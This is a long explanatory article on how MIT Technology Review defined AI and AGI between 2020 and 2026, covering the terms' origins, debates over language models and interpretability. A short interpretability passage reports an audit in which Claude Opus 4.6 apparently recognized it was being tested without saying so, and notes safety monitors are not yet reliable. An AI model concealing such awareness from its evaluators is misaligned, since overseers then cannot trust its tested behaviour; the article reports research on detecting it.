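# MIT Technology Review's attempts to define AI and AGI, 2020 to 2026

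## The words AI and AGI, and the magazine's 2020 explainer

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns MIT Technology Review, a magazine about new technology. The magazine's senior editor for AI, Will Douglas Heaven, wrote three long pieces for general readers about what people mean by "artificial intelligence" (AI) and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They were an explainer on AGI (October 2020), an essay called "What is AI?" (July 2024), and an article that likened belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory (October 2025). AI is the older and looser term. AGI means, roughly, a machine that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but those who use the term disagree about which people, which tasks and how wide a range.

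Heaven has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London. He was previously the founding editor of Future Now, a BBC site on technology and geopolitics, and chief technology editor at New Scientist, according to his MIT Technology Review staff profile (*Will Douglas Heaven*). He also has a master's degree in philosophy from University College London, according to his SXSW London speaker biography (*Will Douglas Heaven*). The magazine's January and February masthead (MIT Technology Review, 2026) still lists him as senior editor for AI.

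### Where "artificial intelligence" came from

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding application. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had recently been collecting papers for a book on the theory of machines. Shannon wanted a modest title, as McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), so they avoided any phrase suggesting machine intelligence and called the book *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and when he had to name a summer workshop soon afterwards, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody has found where. All this comes from his memory some thirty years later, and he told his readers that a historian should check it.

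*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for two months and ten men. McCarthy and Shannon wrote it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines might use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. In their view, the main obstacle was that people did not yet know how to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

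The first people to call their work AI were already pursuing something general. Nothing on their list is confined to chess or any other single task. Half a century later, other researchers decided that the field needed a new word for the same ambition.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop. Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop* says that in a June 1955 meeting Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, doubted there would be money for so visionary a project. McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000 and getting $7,500. Some of the guests never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and by his account they did no real joint work. The name was more successful than the workshop. When McCarthy and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory in 1958, they met enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare", and McCarthy gave the workshop part of the credit.

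Not everyone adopted the term "artificial intelligence." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had come to Dartmouth with a working program, the Logic Theory Machine, when McCarthy and Minsky had only theories, went on calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. McCarthy, who was not neutral, observed that the organizations that held out longest against his term contributed little to the field. "Information processing" describes what a computer does and can be used without taking a view on whether the machine thinks, whereas "artificial intelligence" describes what the researchers hoped the processing would amount to and so raises the question of whether they have achieved it. Heaven's short answer in 2024 was that AI is a catchall for technologies that make computers do things thought to need intelligence in people. This is still a definition by comparison with people,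 and it doesn't specify a method.

### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

By the 1990s most AI researchers worked on systems that did one job. The best known was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some in the field felt that their colleagues had lost sight of its original goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that these researchers took up the term "AGI" to get back to that goal. In the same article, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls the term "a pejorative". She has a point, because saying that you work on general intelligence suggests that everyone else has settled for less.

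*Artificial general intelligence* (Heaven, 2020), the magazine's explainer, begins its account of the name with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who needed a title for a collection of essays on superhuman AI. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence." Legg told Heaven that if the subject was the generality AI systems did not yet have, they should put that in the name. He also liked the sound: "AGI kind of has a ring to it as an acronym." The book came out in 2007.

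That story explains how the term caught on but is wrong about who invented it. TIME notes that the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, ten years before the book. Legg came up with the phrase independently in 2002, and he and Goertzel then popularized it.

The preface to the book *Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges that its definition of AGI is loose. Under that definition, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. It can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and it can learn to solve new ones that it did not know about when it was built. The preface contrasts this with "narrow AI", programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. A second definition from the book, quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, leaves out self-understanding and requires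 the ability to solve general problems, without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a human can. A program could plausibly meet the second definition without understanding itself.

Legg later said that he had no especially clear definition in mind at the time and was thinking of a field of study more than an artifact. That would be a good defence for a field of study, since biologists manage without an agreed definition of life. It works less well once people forecast when the artifact will arrive, because they need some way to tell whether the forecast came true.

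Legg has made such forecasts himself, and has sharpened his definition to go with them. In one version, AGI is a machine that does better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus credits Legg with being clear but calls this wording a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the sense the two had discussed in public the year before. In a later interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg split the term. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and he gave it even odds by 2028. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. The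 split is an improvement, since two people who disagree about whether AGI is two years away or eight may only be disagreeing about whether it has to match an average person or Einstein.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a different definition. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at work rather than on understanding or the mind, so an employer could in principle check whether it had been met by looking at who or what is doing the jobs. A machine that only equalled the average person at every mental task would count as minimal AGI under Legg's definition but fail OpenAI's test, because most paid work is done by people who are better than average at it.

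Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that the economic definition is broken because the work an economy values depends on the technology it already has (Togelius, 2025). Monks' copying of manuscripts by hand was skilled intellectual labour until the printing press. Desktop publishing ended typesetting as a viable job, and computers took over spellchecking. Each time, people moved on to other work, and the list of valuable tasks changed. Read literally, then, the definition implies that civilization has already reached AGI several times. Asking whether machines can do most of the jobs that existed at a certain date would keep the list from changing, but the charter gives no date, and any choice would be somewhat arbitrary.

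### The explainer of October 2020

The subtitle of Heaven's explainer is two questions: are we close, and does it even make sense to try? He opens with Webmind, the startup where Legg worked for Goertzel before either had a name for what they were after. In a paper describing the product, Goertzel presented WebMind as software that could search, mine data and draw maps of the Web, and reported promising early tests in financial decision support. He wrote that it was meant to be "a natural intelligence for the digital world" and did not aim to emulate human intelligence. That makes it an odd starting point for AGI, since nearly every later definition uses human beings as the yardstick.

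Heaven then turns to the book and to the annual AGI conference that Goertzel launched in 2008. Together, he writes, these made AGI "a common buzzword for human-like or superhuman AI". This is the closest he comes to a plain definition in his account of the name, and it covers two different kinds of machine. A machine as capable as a person would have very different consequences from one far more capable than any person, and somebody might reasonably expect one and not the other.

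Heaven next quotes Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook. "I don't like the term AGI," Pesenti told him. "I don't know what it means." Heaven reports that others share this view, and he describes AGI as a catchall for the hopes and fears that surround a whole technology. (He used "catchall" again in 2024, for AI itself.) Contrary to a common misunderstanding, he says, AGI is not really about conscious machines or thinking robots, though many of its enthusiasts dream about those too.

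Heaven makes the case for trying in the same passage. Climate change, failing democracies and public health crises are vastly complex, and machines that could think as well as people or better, faster and without tiring, might give us a better chance of solving them. In support, Heaven quotes the computer scientist I.J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

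The argument is stronger for some of the examples than for others. A tireless researcher would plainly be useful against a new virus, but it is less obvious that democracies fail because they lack intelligence rather than because people want incompatible things. Good's line is about a machine that surpasses people, so it supports the "superhuman" half of Heaven's phrase but has little bearing on the "human-like" half. The explainer describes the benefits of a machine considerably better than people, but not what a human-level one would be good for.

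Legg is the most enthusiastic advocate of AGI in the piece. He recalls that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on "the lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders still got a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. He thought the idea was "coming in from the cold" by 2020.

Heaven explains what AI lacked at the time by distinguishing "one-algorithm" from "one-brain" systems. In a one-algorithm system, engineers can apply the same learning method to many tasks but must train it afresh for each. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one procedure to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the network that had learned chess could not play Go. A one-brain system would hold all its skills together, like a person who can play chess and Go and also cook. Heaven calls moving from one-algorithm to one-brain systems one of the biggest open challenges in AI, but he thinks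 even a one-brain system would fall short of "true intelligence". Borrowing a comparison from Legg, he likens it to a multi-tool, more versatile but still a tool.

This answers the first half of the subtitle fairly clearly. In 2020, Heaven thought that AI was at least two steps from the goal, that researchers had not managed the first step, and that nobody could say exactly what the second was.

His answer to the second half is less direct. Researchers agreed that the systems of the day needed to become more general-purpose, whether or not they were aiming for AGI. Those aiming for it needed general-purpose AI first, so the next piece of work was worth doing on either view. This is sensible, and it lets sceptics and believers work together, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether AGI is a good goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) have since argued that it is not,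 because a widespread emphasis on AGI threatens researchers' ability to give well-motivated answers about what their field should pursue. If they are right, the shared next step is less harmless than it looks, because the distant goal affects which kinds of generality people build and which useful narrow projects they drop.

### GPT-3 and the "greatest trick"

Three months before the explainer, Heaven had written about a system that fitted the explainer's categories rather badly. GPT-3 was a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which OpenAI had described in May 2020 and began to open to selected users in July. It had 175 billion parameters, the values a network adjusts during training, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Heaven's article, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, collected examples of what the first users had produced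 with it: short stories, songs, press releases, guitar tabs and a pastiche of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome about Twitter. One developer used it to generate web-page layouts from requests such as one for a button that looks like a watermelon.

All of this came from one network, so within the world of text, at least, GPT-3 looked more like one brain than one algorithm. Heaven acknowledged its "striking versatility" but attributed it to excellent engineering, "not genuine smarts". He said the model made ridiculous mistakes that showed a total lack of common sense, and that even its successes lacked depth and read like cut-and-paste jobs. He pictured it as a vast scrapbook of internet snippets that the software glued together on demand. He concluded that people have a low bar for spotting intelligence and are easily fooled by things that look smart. "The greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing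 the world it exists," he wrote, inverting an old saying about the Devil.

Programs called AI existed in 2020, so the joke is true only if "AI" means *real* intelligence in a machine, a much stricter sense than the one in the magazine's own section headings. The standfirst of *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* likewise says that the model will not bring us closer to "true intelligence", the phrase Heaven would use in October for what a one-brain AI lacks. He does not define the phrase in the GPT-3 article and says only what fails to qualify.

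The magazine printed a more testable complaint that August. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI, which they described as AI that would let a machine reason broadly, much as people do, without special training for every task. They reported tests that, in their judgement, showed the model had a poor grasp of reality. Others can dispute the choice of tests, but they can also rerun them on the next model and may get a different answer.

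Heaven's two reasons of July 2020 differ in the same way. The howlers were mistakes GPT-3 made at the time, and a later system might not make them. The scrapbook is a claim about how a language model works, and if it is correct, no number of right answers will make the model intelligent. Heaven admitted in the same article that it was unclear how GPT-3 worked internally. He had inferred the scrapbook from the quality of the output, so he would have less evidence for it as the output improved.

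## The 2024 essay "What is AI?" and the dispute over language models

By July 2024 millions of people had used ChatGPT, and Heaven took on the larger question of what AI is. Near the start of *What is AI?* (Heaven, July 2024), he briefly defines AI as a catchall for technologies that do things "thought to require intelligence" in people, such as recognizing faces, driving cars and writing sentences. He immediately adds that even this definition "contains multitudes", and he spends the rest of a very long essay explaining why.

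The definition doesn't explain "intelligence", and the words people usually explain it with, such as "understand" and "reason", are no clearer. One of Heaven's own examples is "understanding speech", which a phone that turns speech into text does in one sense but not in another. Ellie Pavlick, who studies neural networks at Brown University, told Heaven that these words were defined before anybody needed to be really precise about them. The phrase "thought to require" is also a problem, because people change their minds about what requires intelligence. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, remembers a joke from her student days that AI is anything we haven't yet worked out how to do with computers.

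The short answer works well enough as a rough guide to what is called AI, and the magazine has kept it. MIT Technology Review's *What is AI?* (2025), the first email in a course for beginners, repeats it almost word for word, replacing "catchall" with "umbrella term". The editors added that AI is also "aspirational", since much of the research aims at something like human intelligence.

Most of the essay is about large language models. Everyone agrees that such a model is a great deal of mathematics, but people disagree about whether the mathematics amounts to reasoning. Heaven interviewed people who are sure it does, people who are sure it doesn't, and people who would rather wait for better evidence.

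### Bubeck's unicorn

Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research was somewhat sceptical of language models at first. He had tried and failed to get them to solve middle-school problems such as "If xy = 0, what are x and y?" (At least one must be zero, and the other can be anything.) OpenAI gave Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 a few months before launching it in March 2023, and that version solved the problems.

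Such problems are all over the internet, so GPT-4 might have memorized the answers. Bubeck and his colleagues therefore turned to tasks they believed to be new. He and the mathematician Ronen Eldan asked for a proof, in verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and he told Heaven that both of them fell off their chairs at the result. The proof is one of the best known in mathematics, so only the verse was new. Euclid's version multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one, which gives a number that no prime on the list divides. The four lines Heaven prints omit that step, so they are better evidence of GPT-4's skill at writing verse than of its mathematics.

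Bubeck's team had GPT-4 write code to add a horn to a cartoon unicorn drawn in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Bubeck argues that to put the horn in the right place, the model had to read the existing code and work out what it depicted. He calls a few of the team's examples "smoking guns of reasoning". The team published its examples in the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, soon used the paper as the starting point for an article headed "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

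Critics pointed out that Microsoft sold products built on GPT-4 and that outsiders could not check the results, because the team had used a version available only inside Microsoft and OpenAI. Bubeck concedes that guardrails restrict what the public version can do. One group asked the public version to draw the unicorn in Processing, a different coding language. It produced a passable unicorn but could not flip it or rotate it by 90 degrees. Other researchers found online forums devoted to drawing animals in LaTeX. Bubeck replied that his team knew about the forums and had searched the internet thoroughly for every query in the paper. In response, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused him of lying. Bubeck's team had already admitted in the paper that its approach was not rigorous.

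Bubeck told Heaven that, more than a year later, nobody had given him a convincing argument that the unicorn was not real reasoning. But his team made the claim, so the burden of proof is on them. The failed rotation counts against him, since somebody who knows what a drawing shows can usually turn it on its side. However, that test used a different version of the model working in a different language. The worry about memorized answers was also reasonable for GPT-4 in particular. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, recounts that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

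### The octopus

The best-known argument on the other side is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They call the text itself "form" and define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*, but a pure language model's training data contains only expressions, without the intents.

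They make the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope and does not know that the words refer to them. But he knows how B used to reply to similar messages, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with that, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave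 GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story supports the principle that text alone does not connect words to things. It also supports a prediction that a sensitive enough test would expose an octopus who doesn't understand meaning. People keep finding new things to say, so he would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. Bender and Koller say that more text would not help. The prediction looks much weaker now than in 2020, since any current chatbot can give A usable advice about the bear.

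A defender could answer that chatbots do not test the prediction, because their makers no longer train them on form alone. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code paired with tests of what each program should output. Companies now do a good deal of extra training. Mitchell describes workers who pick the best of several answers so the model can learn from their choices, and says ChatGPT and its rivals are "not simply language models". This answer saves the argument, but it also means the argument does not apply to the products people are arguing about.

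Bender has not narrowed her claim. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says that today's chatbots are at a fundamental level "also only manipulating linguistic form". To support this, she also needs to show that their extra training adds no link to the world.

Bender's explanation of why people are so easily taken in does not depend on that. She says people always make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it and working out what that mind meant. They do this by reflex, so they do it for a machine too. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA (1966) followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

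The label "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, and others. The label refers to a system that stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about harms, including the environmental impact of large models and the abusive language they pick up. After a conflict over the paper, Google forced out Gebru and co-author Margaret Mitchell.

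### What Pavlick and Olah found

Pavlick and Chris Olah, who studies how language models work internally at the AI company Anthropic, belong to what Heaven calls the wait-and-see camp, though neither is quite neutral. Pavlick disagrees with Bender and Koller and thinks there are "actally some sparks" in the models, though maybe not of AGI. Olah finds it hard to reconcile what he sees with the extreme version of the stochastic parrot view.

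Shortly before the essay came out, Anthropic's researchers had recorded which parts of its model Claude 3 became active on which inputs. Heaven compares the method to an MRI scan. The researchers found patterns of activity that went with abstract subjects such as deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities. Such a pattern shows that the model distinguishes text about deception from other text, but not what it does with that distinction, which Olah admitted his team did not know.

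Pavlick's result is smaller and easier to interpret. Her team found that a language model used the same encoding to get from "France" to "Paris" as from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When Heaven remarked that this almost sounded smart, Pavlick replied, "No, it's literally a lookup table." She was struck that the model had formed the table during training, without a programmer putting it there.

### Whether behaviour is enough

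Anyone who judges a machine by its answers will not care whether it uses a table. Alan Turing took roughly that view in 1950. He thought "thinking" was too hard to define, so he proposed a test instead. A questioner types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight. If the questioner cannot tell which is which, then in Turing's view we may as well say the computer thinks.

Heaven describes a 1952 BBC radio panel on which Turing's Manchester colleagues pressed him on whether machines could think. The mathematician Maxwell Newman said a programmer could easily make a machine print "I don't like this new program", but conceded that this would only be a trick. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson wanted a machine that printed the sentence *because* it didn't like the new program. Turing doubted that looking for the right process would help. He said that once people can see cause and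 effect at work in a brain, they stop calling it thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey work". He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as whatever mental processes we don't understand.

In Pavlick's exchange with Heaven, the model's grasp of capital cities sounded clever until Pavlick explained the mechanism. If every explanation has that effect, looking inside a model can only lower people's opinion of it, and the same would be true of looking inside a brain.

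The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reply to Turing in 1981. He imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a vast table, where its programmers have entered every possible answer to every possible question. Anybody typing to it would judge it intelligent, but in Block's words it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displayed would be the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a machine produces it. Nobody could build the table, because there are far too many possible conversations, but Block's argument only requires it to be conceivable.

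Pavlick's model is an awkward case for both men. Like Block's machine, it has a table, but Block gave the credit to the programmers who filled in his machine's table, and no programmers filled in this one. A defender of Block could say that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the training text. But the model used the same encoding for different countries, so it had picked out something the pairs have in common.

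How a system gets its answers also matters in practice. The Yale Review article describes a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. It would therefore have been less likely to detect a malignant lesion in a photograph that a patient took at home without a ruler. Pavlick told Heaven that behaviour is the only thing researchers know how to measure reliably, and that anything beyond it requires a commitment to some theory of intelligence. That is true, but asking whether a network relies on the ruler requires no such theory.

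### Proofs and mechanisms in 2026

Critics could always suspect that the training data contained something similar to the unicorn, but that suspicion is much harder to maintain about the mathematics of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

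There is no such dispute about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. OpenAI released an AI disproof in November, and it passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, counts the conjecture among the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The model could not have memorized the disproof, because nobody had written one. It may well have combined known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

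In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the magazine's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender (2026) object that the mathematical results announced that summer turned out to be less novel than they looked once experts had examined them. Novelty is a fair question to ask of each result, but even a proof that is only somewhat new did not come out of a table of stored answers.

The proofs also address one of Block's complaints, that Turing's test depends on how gullible the questioner is. Lean rejects a proof with a mistake in it, however fluent. Block's main objection still applies, because a proof is still output. A program that generated symbols at random and ran each string through Lean would also find valid proofs, given an enormous amount of time, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. OpenAI's agents cannot have worked that way, because 88 hours is far too short, but the proof alone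 does not show how they did work.

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, tries to find that out. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety within six to eighteen months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need had grown more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

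*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team had to check them by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so.

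Checks like these matter because several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Heaven's comparison with an MRI scan therefore also fits the risk of false findings, though he is unlikely to have intended that.

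Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design faults. If he is right, researchers may be able to answer Block's question about how a model produces its behaviour sooner than Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect.

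### "A kind of wish fulfillment"

Heaven writes at the end of the essay that AI is "an idea, a vision, a kind of wish fulfillment," not ChatGPT or neural networks. He does not think it is humanlike, and he stands by his 2020 line that AI's greatest trick was convincing the world it exists.

This verdict conflates several questions. In the same paragraph, Heaven calls "artificial intelligence" a helpful shorthand for a raft of technologies, and in that sense ChatGPT is certainly AI. Whether those technologies are humanlike depends on what they do and how they do it, which is what Bubeck, Bender and Pavlick were arguing about. Wish fulfilment explains why people believe in AI, but people can believe something because they want it and still be right. For example, people eventually built aeroplanes after long dreaming of flight, a dream that Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about intelligent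 machines, mentions in the essay.

The trick has the same weakness. Heaven says that people instinctively see intelligence in certain kinds of behaviour, "whether it's there or not". If so, our impressions are poor evidence that a chatbot is intelligent, though they don't show that it lacks intelligence. His history of the word is better supported, since people did have the idea of a thinking machine long before there was any machine they could apply it to.

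Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto, published a reply that autumn with a much more definite answer. In *What is AI?*, Logan (2024) defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals that one desires. He argues that desires require emotions, which computers lack, so an AI device is only a tool, and the intelligence belongs to the people who build and use it. He compares the device to an encyclopedia that looks things up automatically. He would keep the abbreviation "AI" but avoid spelling it out.

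Logan's conclusion follows quickly because he builds it into his definition, which he doesn't apply consistently. He says that a bacterium has more intelligence than an AI device, which means either that bacteria have emotions or that intelligence doesn't require them. The encyclopedia comparison is also less convincing now, since an encyclopedia contains only what somebody already knows. Logan's claim that people formulate the problems has held up better, because mathematicians had posed both Navier–Stokes and the Hirsch conjecture long before an AI solved them.

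Bender agrees with Heaven that AI is not one thing, and in her 2026 article she declines to define it. She discusses the uses of the term separately, including AI as a research field, an approach to studying the mind, a parlour trick and an ideology. This avoids Heaven's muddle, because a reader can accept what she says about the research field and reject what she says about the parlour trick.

She also holds that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the systems under the label are separate and purpose-built. The second claim is true of protein-folding software and chess programs, but less true of machine translation and text generation, which she lists separately although a single language model now does both. Her reason for objecting to the label still holds. She argues that it lets salespeople use the credibility of chatbots to sell quite different products,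 and her list of things sold as AI includes software that is supposed to tell from a photo of a face whether the person is a criminal.

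## The politics of AGI talk in the 2024 essay and the 2025 "conspiracy theory" article

In the 2024 essay in MIT Technology Review, Heaven thinks definitions matter because people who buy AI software often have only the seller's word for what it is, and governments are not much better placed. He asks, "if we don't know what we're being sold, who's the dupe?" Heads of state and lawmakers summon industry leaders and outspoken scientists to tell them what AI can do and how scared to be, while companies are building it into search engines, word processors and phones.

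His own example is more encouraging than that. When a US Senate committee took evidence on AI in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat next to Gary Marcus, so the senators heard both a seller and a critic. They still had to decide whom to believe, and an agreed definition of AI would not have helped much, because Altman and Marcus disagree mainly about what neural networks can do.

### "A new kind of digital species"

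In an April 2024 TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, recalled his six-year-old nephew asking him what AI was. His best answer was "a new kind of digital species". He thought "tool" no longer captured what the technology could do, and he said names and metaphors matter for getting the benefits of AI while limiting its downsides.

Heaven agrees that language matters but asks, "Whose language? And whose downsides?" Microsoft stands to make billions from the products Suleyman was describing. Calling them a species suggests that they have agency and powers nobody has seen before. It also makes it easier to forget that, like any tool, they have a manufacturer who must answer for their defects.

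The commercial motive doesn't explain everything Suleyman said, though. He also warned that "we cannot control what we don't understand", which is an odd way to reassure customers. And other people with AI to sell describe it quite differently. Dor Skuler's company, Intuition Robotics, makes a lamp-like companion for older people called ElliQ and designs it to be obviously a machine. If a customer seems confused about that, the company takes the device back. (Skuler still called ElliQ "she" throughout his interview with Heaven.)

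### The TESCREAL thesis

Heaven thinks readers need to understand the mindset of the people who build AI and explain it to regulators. He cites Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argue that seven overlapping beliefs and movements drive the pursuit of AGI. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible. Longtermists believe our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

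Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They would rather see researchers work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols can be developed. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which gives the price of the promised utopia as seven trillion dollars and attributes the figure to Altman.

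In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains the two stages of its historical argument. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second wave came with genetic engineering and left the choice to individuals and parents. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of this second wave. Transhumanism is also directly linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), Torres adds that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, sent an email containing racist claims about intelligence in 1996, when he was a graduate student. Bostrom apologized for it in 2023.

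Heaven reports the thesis sympathetically but admits that it sounds rather silly when laid out without nuance, and that Gebru's audience laughed when she described parts of it in a talk. He also says that few people would call themselves committed members of these schools. One who did, possibly as a joke, was the investor Marc Andreessen. Torres notes that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

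In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes that people given the label share some assumptions. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research indefinitely. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

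Brennan objects that Torres treats these common premises as a single creed, as if anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs must accept the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is factual. People who believe AI could wipe out humanity within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

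That reply doesn't address the charge of eugenics. Some people in these communities defend what they call liberal eugenics, in which parents choose without state coercion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selective breeding in one paragraph and sets it aside because it would be slow and face major political and moral hurdles. So Gebru and Torres are right that an interest in improving human biology survives, but that alone doesn't show that the old prejudices survive with it and cause today's harms. A face-recognition system that works badly on dark skin does the same damage even if its makers have never thought about AGI.

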